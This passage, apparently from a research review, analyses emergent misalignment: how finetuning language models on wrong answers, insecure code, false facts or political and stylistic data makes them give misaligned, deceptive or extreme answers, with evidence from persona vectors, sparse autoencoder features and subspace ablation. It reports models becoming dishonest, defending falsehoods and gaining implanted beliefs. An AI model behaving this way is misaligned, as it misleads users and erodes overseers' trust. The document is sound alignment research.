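Before any finetuning, the rate was 26.9%. Only medicine shows a clear rise with the severity of the errors, and some of the differences arise because correct data made the model less deceptive. The benchmark's categories are small (one seems to have only about 16 cases), so the smaller differences may be noise. The evidence that flawed mathematics leads to lying is therefore suggestive, but stronger for some situations than others.

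Finetuning on narrow falsehoods seems to leave general knowledge intact. Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical answers into ordinary training data and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from anatomy to law. Llama scored 69.8% without any bad answers and 69.5% when they equalled 20% of the ordinary data. Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score fell by about a quarter when bad answers equalled 1% of the ordinary data, but its MMLU score was no worse than the control's even at 20%. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found little loss on MMLU, even in models that had become badly misaligned.

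A multiple-choice exam could miss some errors. The models in *Knowingly Wrong* wrote false answers in their own words but gave the correct option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions on the same subject. It would be better to ask the model finetuned on falsehoods open-ended questions about tax, history and nutrition, and compare its answers with those of a model finetuned on correct data.

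Finetuning a model on false claims about food safety can make it push back less against other false beliefs. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned GPT-4.1 separately on three sets of answers to 100 questions about handling food. One set was accurate, one was pseudoscience, and one was accurate but written in the tone of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. They then gave the models prompts from users with dangerous delusions and scored how firmly the models pushed back, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.74, and the model trained on pseudoscience scored 0.10. The pseudoscience model also gave extreme answers to 69% of open questions about social groups, compared with 0% for the original.

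Yet the model trained on accurate answers in a wellness tone scored 0.58. Its training data contained no more falsehoods than the accurate set, so the loss of 0.16 must come from the tone or from finetuning itself. That is a quarter of the loss caused by pseudoscience. A model trained on promotional copy for dietary supplements scored 0.59, although research supported every claim in the copy and only the emphasis was selective. These results are consistent with the idea that a model detects untruthful sources partly by style, and that training on a style can change other behaviour even when the content is true. They also make the pseudoscience result harder to interpret, since that dataset may have combined false claims with a distinctive style.

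### Single false facts

Models can also learn a false fact without becoming unreliable in general. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then finetuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

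The change spread well beyond direct questions. A model trained on the cake claim used 450°F when it wrote software for a smart oven, and the claim affected its answers about safety in commercial bakeries. A model trained on a false law of gravity gave different estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Someone who believed these claims would reach the same conclusions by ordinary reasoning. A general variable for untruthfulness would have caused errors on subjects logically unrelated to cakes, such as income tax, but the tests didn't cover those subjects.

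Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the apparent source of a claim mattered. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent, and found no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the implanted belief on some tests, but those edits also made the documents more generic. The finding about sources seems to conflict with the experiments in which models learned to trust a reliable tag. In those experiments, though, other training text had shown which tag was reliable. The cake documents all agreed with each other, so training on them did little to teach the model to distinguish between sources.

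Sutradhar and Roger tested directly whether training on one falsehood affects others, again by looking for words such as "false" in a model's translated activations. The original model scored 0.534 for a false fact in the prompt and 0.007 for a true one. After training on documents that supported one false fact, a model scored 0.006 for that fact, about the same as the original model's score for a true one, but still 0.324 for false facts it had not trained on. The fall from 0.534 to 0.324 could be a mild general effect of learning a falsehood or a side effect of finetuning. Training another model on true documents in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

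Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, included a control of this kind. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matched copies on the true versions. One model, Qwen3.5 9B, lost 4.39 points on MMLU after the false training. Splitting the loss as before, this time with the true version as the control, gives

−4.39 = −4.08 − 0.31.

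Almost all of the loss also occurred with true statements, and the remaining 0.31 points could easily be due to chance. For false statements about the spleen, the total loss was about 8 points, of which only 0.21 points came from the statements being false. Without the matched copies, these results would have looked like strong evidence that one kind of false statement makes a model wrong about many subjects.

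Even closely related answers changed less than expected. Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game that asks a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four cities, and uses the replies to pick one of eight capitals. After training on false capitals, eight models preferred the false capital at least 95% of the time in direct tests. In the game, the same training raised the share of false capitals by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The implanted facts in *Believe It or Not* spread much further, perhaps because its documents were varied. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents made a claim affect more of a model's reasoning, even when the added variety had little effect on answers to direct questions.

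A finetuned model may also repeat a false story without its false number. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts that reported more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police had charged 24 people over fires they believed were deliberately lit. After this training, 15 of 36 generated accounts of the fires mentioned arson arrests, often without the inflated number, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. The change again spread to related content, in this case other questions about the fires.

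### Changes along political lines

The effects of finetuning can spread widely even when the training text contains no clear falsehood. Graham and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers that leaned either right or left but were factually defensible. The right-leaning version moved right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning version moved left. Both also shifted on everyday matters such as food and holiday plans. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, showed almost no change.

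Musical taste had a similar effect. A model trained on 100 conversations in the voice of a conservative, working-class fan of country music gave more right-wing answers to political questions, and about half of its answers to the open questions about social groups contained extreme content. Five training examples in a prompt shifted the original model's answers in the same direction, but by less. The original model therefore seems to have already associated these tastes with these opinions, and finetuning strengthened the association.

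Some of the change went beyond politics. Graham and colleagues scored extreme content from 0 to 1 on two sets of prompts, one designed to bring out hard-right views and the other hard-left views:

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Food-safety pseudoscience | 0.63 | 0.60 |

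The right-leaning model became more extreme on both sets, so it had apparently also become more likely to produce extreme content of either kind. This is clearest in the pseudoscience model, which scored almost equally on the two sets. After finetuning, the models' accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original. Finetuning on economics answers can therefore change a model's apparent politics and make it more or less likely to offend, with almost no effect on its arithmetic.

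Training a model for truthfulness can also shift its politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score other models' answers to guide their training, on several popular truthfulness datasets. The reward models tended to become left-leaning. Existing reward models, trained on people's preferences between answers, already leaned the same way, and larger ones leaned further. The truthfulness datasets may contain political patterns, or the models may have learned from pretraining text that sources with certain politics are more often right about the questions in those datasets. In either case, researchers can't assume that only truthfulness spreads from such training.

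## What spreads after finetuning: falsehood, bad intent or disbelief

GPT-4o can suggest robbing a bank after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, so the training must have changed something that affects its answers on both subjects. This could be a variable for untruthful sources, but other variables may explain the change better, because a suggestion to rob a bank is not a false statement and finetuning on narrow falsehoods leaves most general knowledge intact.

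### Five explanations

A model finetuned on thousands of wrong answers to cookery questions might learn to imitate a source that is often wrong, one that wants to cause harm, one that doesn't care about the consequences, or one that knowingly says false things. Its answers on other subjects could also change without it imitating any source, because training adjusts parts of the network that many subjects share.

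Three kinds of training text help to tell these explanations apart: false but harmless text, such as wrong answers to trivia questions; accurate but harmful text, such as instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house; and honest errors, such as those in a conscientious Victorian doctor's advice.

| What spreads | After harmless falsehoods | After true but harmful text | After honest errors |
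|---|---|---|---|
| Untruthfulness | More false answers on all subjects | No change | More false answers on all subjects |
| Malice | Little change, unless the errors look like sabotage | More malicious answers | Little change |
| Recklessness | Some change, if the errors look careless | More dangerous advice | Little change, if the writer took care |
| Knowing falsehood | More lying, especially if the errors are obvious | No change | Little change |
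| A by-product of training | Depends on the form of the text and the test questions | The same | The same |

The predictions overlap because some of these traits go together in people. Liars are probably more malicious than average, so a model that learned to imitate a liar might give malicious answers too. The usual measure, the share of answers that a grading model judges misaligned, also combines different kinds of bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with the same share of misaligned answers on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues can be misaligned in different ways.

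### The same code for a different purpose

In their original study, Betley and colleagues separated content from intent by finetuning a model on nearly the same insecure code but presenting it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

The code was just as flawed in both cases, so its flaws alone can't explain the misalignment. A programmer who slips a vulnerability into a customer's software is probably malicious or reckless, but one who writes the same code for a security teacher is being helpful. The comparison doesn't distinguish malice from knowing deceit, because presenting the code as course material removes both.

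Developers have turned this finding into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training prompts. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

Inoculation may hide misalignment without preventing it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe work by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculated models passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their training data.

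The result has also failed to replicate in a smaller model. Nadaf finetuned Qwen2.5 14B on both versions of the code and sampled 400 answers from each finetuned model. Models trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version, so the order was, if anything, reversed. At the first step of training, insecure code did raise the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the educational version, as expected, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets had in common.

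### Falsehoods that harm nobody

Insecure code and bad medical advice are both flawed and dangerous. To study falsehood without danger, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They told a model to answer incorrectly, then asked it three times to make its answers even more wrong. Another model graded every answer for wrongness, and the researchers used the grades to sort the answers into five datasets per subject. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, one mild answer was Madrid, a middling one was London, and one of the worst had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. (London is hardly more wrong than Madrid, so the grades are only approximate.)

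After Qwen3.6 27B was finetuned on the mildest mathematics errors, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after finetuning on the worst errors. In all four subjects, misalignment increased with how strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers. The correlations were above 0.8 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and above 0.7 on a second set of questions.

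These results are hard to explain by harmful content, since a wrong location for the Eiffel Tower isn't dangerous. They are also hard to explain by a variable for untruthfulness, because the final answers were wrong in all five mathematics datasets, yet the worst errors caused at least 15 times as much misalignment as the mildest. The amount of falsehood could account for part of that increase, since the worst solutions contain several wrong steps and the mildest contain only one. But misalignment also rose with disbelief for the trivia answers, which are single sentences.

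The pattern is easier to explain if the speaker knows the statements are false, because the more obvious an error is, the less likely the speaker is to believe it. An honest person could put a famous building in the wrong city, but nobody sincerely believes that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, that the misalignment comes from a conflict inside the model, which learns to state answers to which it still assigns low probability in multiple-choice questions. Their experiment can't separate this from an inference about the speaker, because the errors the model rates as unlikely are mostly ones that any speaker would disbelieve. Training on a Victorian doctor's sincere but false beliefs could separate the two explanations, because the model would rate the claims as unlikely but the text would give no evidence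 that the doctor was lying.

Other studies don't find that the effect grows as the errors get worse. Wang and colleagues saw slightly more misalignment after subtle errors than after obvious ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that subtle errors often made models about as dishonest as severe ones, and in one model subtle errors in mathematics and code increased dishonesty more. Subtly bad advice may be better evidence of malice than absurd advice, which could be a joke. Someone who recommends daily aspirin for nosebleeds seems more sinister than someone who recommends more time in the sauna. This can't explain the mathematics result, although that study measured dishonesty under pressure, not malicious answers in general.

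### One false fact, presented in two ways

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time. They began with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly knew, including the result of the Brexit referendum and the legalisation of cannabis in Germany. For each fact, they had a model answer the same 120 questions under three different instructions:

| Version | Instructions for the Brexit example |
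|---|---|
| True | Leave won, and the model is certain of it |
| Instructed falsehood | Answer incorrectly, on the basis that Remain won, and never admit that this is false |
| Coherent story | In this world Remain won, with these consequences, and the model is certain of it |

They then deleted the instructions and finetuned on the questions and answers alone. Models trained on either false version stated the false fact but differed in how strongly a truth probe still favoured the true one. The researchers call this difference the surviving belief in the true fact.

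Among models trained on the instructed falsehoods, surviving belief correlated at 0.96 with misalignment on the questions from Betley and colleagues. This excludes one outlier, the claim about Pluto, which misaligned the model more than surviving belief predicted. With 11 facts, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.85 to 0.99. On the second set of questions, the correlation was 0.77, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

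The coherent story caused less misalignment than the instructed falsehood for 11 of the 12 facts. If the presentation made no difference, this would happen for 11 or more facts only about 0.3% of the time. Both versions make the same false claim in reply to the same questions, so a variable for untruthfulness should have moved about equally in both. The main difference is whether the answers fit a speaker who believes the claim. The comparison therefore favours knowing falsehood over falsehood itself as the source of the misalignment.

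The evidence about belief is mostly correlational, however, because nobody set the model's belief directly. The same training produced both the surviving belief and the misalignment, and a third factor, such as how famous a fact is, could affect both. Belief also can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the coherent stories were less misaligned than other models with the same level of surviving belief.

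The texts also differ. A model told to deceive wrote one set of answers, and a model playing along with a story wrote the other. A classifier that only counted words distinguished the two sets with 89% accuracy, but only 60% on a fact it had not seen before. The instructed answers also scored higher for sycophancy on all seven facts where the researchers measured it. The finetuned model may have detected signs of an insincere writer in the wording. That would fit an inference about the source, and it wouldn't require the text to conflict with the model's own beliefs.

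Imitating a deceptive writer's wording can't be the only cause of emergent misalignment, though. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the ones a grader rewards more likely. When the grader rewarded inaccurate answers, the models became misaligned, even though this training included no text by a deceptive writer. Some of them began to mention other characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona".

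An even better test would use true claims that the model disbelieves. Suppose a country repeals a well-known law after a model's training data ends. A report of the repeal would be true, but it would contradict what the model had learned. If finetuning on such reports caused misalignment, the cause would be disbelief rather than falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that such an update looks just like a false fact to the model, but they didn't test any true updates.

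### Does falsehood leave a common trace?

Persona vectors offer another way to look for a shared variable. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how strongly each training dataset activated eight persona vectors in the original model, including those for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. Both false versions of a fact scored higher than the true version on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the model's activations differed between true and false text before any finetuning. But the instructed falsehoods and the coherent stories scored about the same, so the scores didn't predict which would cause more misalignment.

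The dishonesty direction also doesn't provide a common scale across subjects. Within each of the four subjects, dishonesty scores generally rose with the wrongness of the answers, with a median correlation of 0.80. Across all 20 datasets, however, the correlation between dishonesty scores and misalignment was only 0.05. Sports answers started from such a low baseline that even the worst ones scored below zero for dishonesty. Machiavellianism predicted misalignment much better across the 20 datasets, at 0.78, which suggests that bad intent is a better candidate than dishonesty for what the four subjects share. These figures come from a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B.

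### Training on true or harmless text

Harmless, sincere text can also cause these changes, so falsehood and malice can't be the only causes. Woodruff found in 2025 that training a model on unpopular tastes can cause emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, which is neither dangerous nor false in any ordinary sense. Training on such tastes shifted a model's activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, with a cosine of 0.80 between the two shifts.

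A model might infer that someone with such tastes enjoys annoying people and might also give harmful answers. The model would then be inferring something about the source, but not that the source is untruthful. The result is similar to the earlier finding that accurate promotional copy for dietary supplements made a model less willing to challenge delusions.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting. After finetuning, misaligned answers about gender equality still rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model, and those about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The models apparently applied a good habit in a setting where it did harm. Since this can happen without a model inferring a bad character, a wide change in behaviour isn't by itself evidence that it has inferred one.

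Finetuning on sincere but outdated text can make a model answer unrelated questions as a writer from an earlier period would. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model trained on archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for most of the 1880s. A general variable for untruthfulness would not explain why the model gave the number 38. The model seems to have learned something more specific, such as the date at which the speaker is writing.

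### Several bad characters

To find out what finetuning changes inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection, in this case 2.1 million. They looked for features that became more active after finetuning on wrong answers, then added the best candidates to the original model's activations one at a time. The ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment included these:

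| Feature | Text that activates it | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotations from morally questionable characters | The strongest; more active in every misaligned model they examined |
| Sarcastic advice | Long satirical passages of bad advice | Among the four strongest |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech | More active after obviously wrong advice; can cause factual errors |
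| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines by fictional characters | More active after obviously wrong advice; can cause absurd answers |
| Understatement | Stories that play down something serious | More active after subtly wrong advice |

The toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. The feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Malice and factual error are therefore at least partly separate in this model.

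The combination of active features also depended on the training data. Insecure code produced the most unusual combination, and obvious errors activated sarcasm features more than subtle errors did. This makes sense if the model is inferring a speaker, since someone who advises a patient never to see a doctor is quite likely to be joking. Satire and malicious advice can contain the same sentences in pretraining text, so the model could reasonably infer either kind of speaker.

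None of the ten features represents an honest but ignorant source. GPT-4o may still have such a feature, because Wang and colleagues selected features for their power to cause malicious answers, which an ignorant character would rarely give. A search for features that raise the rate of ordinary factual errors on many subjects would be a fairer test of the persona hypothesis.

If dishonesty were all that spread, making a misaligned model honest should also make it aligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a test of this in Llama 3.3 70B. Training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty with two methods:

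| Model | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0% |
| After risky financial advice | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered with the first method | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered with the second method | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Both methods made the model more honest than it had originally been, but the first removed only 41% of the misalignment and the second only 49%. The first method removed less misalignment even though it produced the more honest model. Dishonesty seems to be only part of what spread.

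Misaligned models also don't behave quite like liars, who know the truth and say something else. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a misaligned model in which a probe's reading of falsehoods about atrocities had shifted towards true. When challenged, the model defended its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 35% for true statements it had made. It also used the false claims in later reasoning 82% of the time. This is more like a character with extreme convictions than one who knowingly deceives. The probe may partly detect how expected a statement is, not whether the model believes it, but the model's behaviour also suggests belief.

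Even if deliberate falsehoods in the training data trigger the change, the resulting character need not be a liar. A model might learn from many such falsehoods that the assistant is hostile, and then give the assistant the beliefs that hostile people tend to have.

### A shared representation of recklessness

Nadaf looked for a shared bad character in a model before any finetuning. The model wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then read that response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was identical both times, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf used many such differences to extract the four most important directions in each of four domains, including code, finance and sports. The four directions for each domain together form a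 subspace.

The recklessness subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical. Each has 4 dimensions in a space of 5,120, so two random ones would overlap by about 4 / 5,120 = 0.00078. The actual overlap is 657 times as large, but almost any meaningful contrast will far exceed chance in such a large space. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, by 0.801. But the shared part of the recklessness subspaces overlapped with the shared part of the style subspaces by only 0.182, so recklessness isn't just a style.

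Nadaf then removed the recklessness subspace from the activations throughout finetuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the recklessness subspace to the original model, without finetuning, raised misalignment step by step to 45.4%. The subspace can therefore produce misalignment, and finetuning on the bad data seems to produce it only through this subspace or something close to it.

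However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have prevented the model from portraying any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after finetuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so a model that has already learned the behaviour can still be misaligned without the subspace.

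The more important limitation for the persona hypothesis is that the subspace is defined by the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers, which differs from the contrast between false and true statements. A reckless adviser may accurately describe how to dive without training, and a cautious one may be mistaken about tax law. A follow-up study could repeat the procedure with descriptions of a well-meaning speaker who is often wrong and one who is reliably right. If the resulting subspaces also overlapped across domains, and overlapped little with the one for recklessness, they would be good evidence of a separate variable for unreliable sources.

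All of these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters, the same one in which the educational control failed. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the subspace came from pretraining text.

### Inferring a speaker

The most developed version of the idea that models infer a source is Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. This one principle accounts for the educational control, inoculation prompting and the 38 states. It also predicts that a small, well-meant falsehood can do damage. On this account, training an assistant to claim that it doesn't know its confidential instructions should make it more willing to lie in general, whereas training it to say that it can't reveal them should be safe.

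A simple calculation shows how wrong answers could suggest bad intent even if saboteurs are rare. Suppose that 99 out of 100 bad sources are careless people who are wrong 30% of the time, and the other is a saboteur who is always wrong. After n wrong answers in a row, the odds that the source is the saboteur are

(1 / 99) × (1 / 0.3)ⁿ.

The probability that the answers come from a saboteur is 55% after four wrong answers and 99.9% after ten. Most datasets in these experiments contain thousands of wrong answers and no right ones, which a careless person wouldn't produce. This may be why mixing in correct answers weakens the effect. It also makes these datasets a poor model of unreliable internet sources, which are right much of the time.

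The account is so flexible that it can be hard to refute. If insecure code had not caused misalignment, its supporters could have explained that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not criminals. Their best reply is that the training examples repeatedly added flaws nobody had asked for, which is unusual even for careless programmers. But predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing than explanations given afterwards. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully an assistant's character explains its behaviour.

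### The easier solution

Another reply, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute to Soligo and colleagues (2026), is that models learn the broad solution because the training algorithm finds it more easily than the narrow one.

Suppose that a model is learning to give bad answers on k topics. Its tendency to do so on topic i is s + tᵢ, where s is a variable that all topics share and tᵢ affects only one topic. All of these start at 0, and training continues until the sum reaches 1 for every topic. At each step, training changes tᵢ in proportion to the remaining error on topic i, but it changes s in proportion to the total error on all k topics. The shared variable therefore moves k times as fast and ends at

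k / (k + 1).

With ten topics, the shared variable accounts for 91% of the change, even though the model could have learned the task by changing only the topic-specific variables. A topic that was never in the training data therefore changes almost as much as the topics that were.

This is consistent with the persona selection model, since the calculation works for any variable the topics already share, and a representation of the speaker is a natural candidate. But the calculation also implies that the variable that training shifts need not be the one that best describes the data. If a model has a strong variable for toxic characters and only a weak one for ignorant characters, training on ignorant answers might still shift the toxic one.

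Zhao and colleagues proposed another explanation, which they call the piggyback hypothesis. Their method, based on this hypothesis, can reduce misalignment after training on harmful data, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that how it affects misalignment caused by false but harmless information is still unknown.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that training produces a generally evil character. They trained six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts that allow a harmful answer. After training, the models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's activations. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. A generally evil model should have behaved badly on distant prompts too. Part of this pattern could come from open-ended prompts, which leave more room for evil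 answers and were also closer to the three advice datasets, though not to the insecure code.

They also found that misalignment depends on the form of the data. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average across the datasets and models they tested. The content stayed the same, so it should have implied much the same about the writer's honesty.

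Training on medical advice and training on financial advice changed the activations in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Ordinary cosines can be misleading, so a further test by Li and colleagues is more informative. They took a model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This shows that, in the medical model, the two kinds of training didn't move a single variable in the same way.

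In Nadaf's results, three models finetuned separately on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports changed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. This is compatible with the finding above if different kinds of bad advice shift models in a shared direction and insecure code doesn't always do so.

Some of the differences may also come from incidental properties of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training text. In its experiments, differences in answer length explained much of why a few good examples appeared to cure the misalignment almost immediately. Nadaf replies that this casts doubt on the apparent cure but not on the misalignment itself.

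### Errors on several subjects at once

If a model infers what kind of source it is imitating, bad answers on four subjects should be stronger evidence of a generally bad source than the same number of bad answers on one. There is no clear reason to expect this difference if the broad change is only a by-product. Nadaf tested the prediction using a fixed amount of bad data from either one subject or four.

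The results depend on the measure. Training one model on four domains raised the probability of misaligned answers more than combining four separately trained models did, as the inference account predicts. But when Nadaf measured that probability relative to the probability of good answers, combining the separate models raised it more. When the models generated answers, the one trained on four domains was misaligned 26.9% of the time and models trained on one domain averaged 15.4%, but with so few test prompts the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). A model trained on a matched mixture of harmless data was misaligned only 1.0% of the time, so variety alone did not cause the misalignment.
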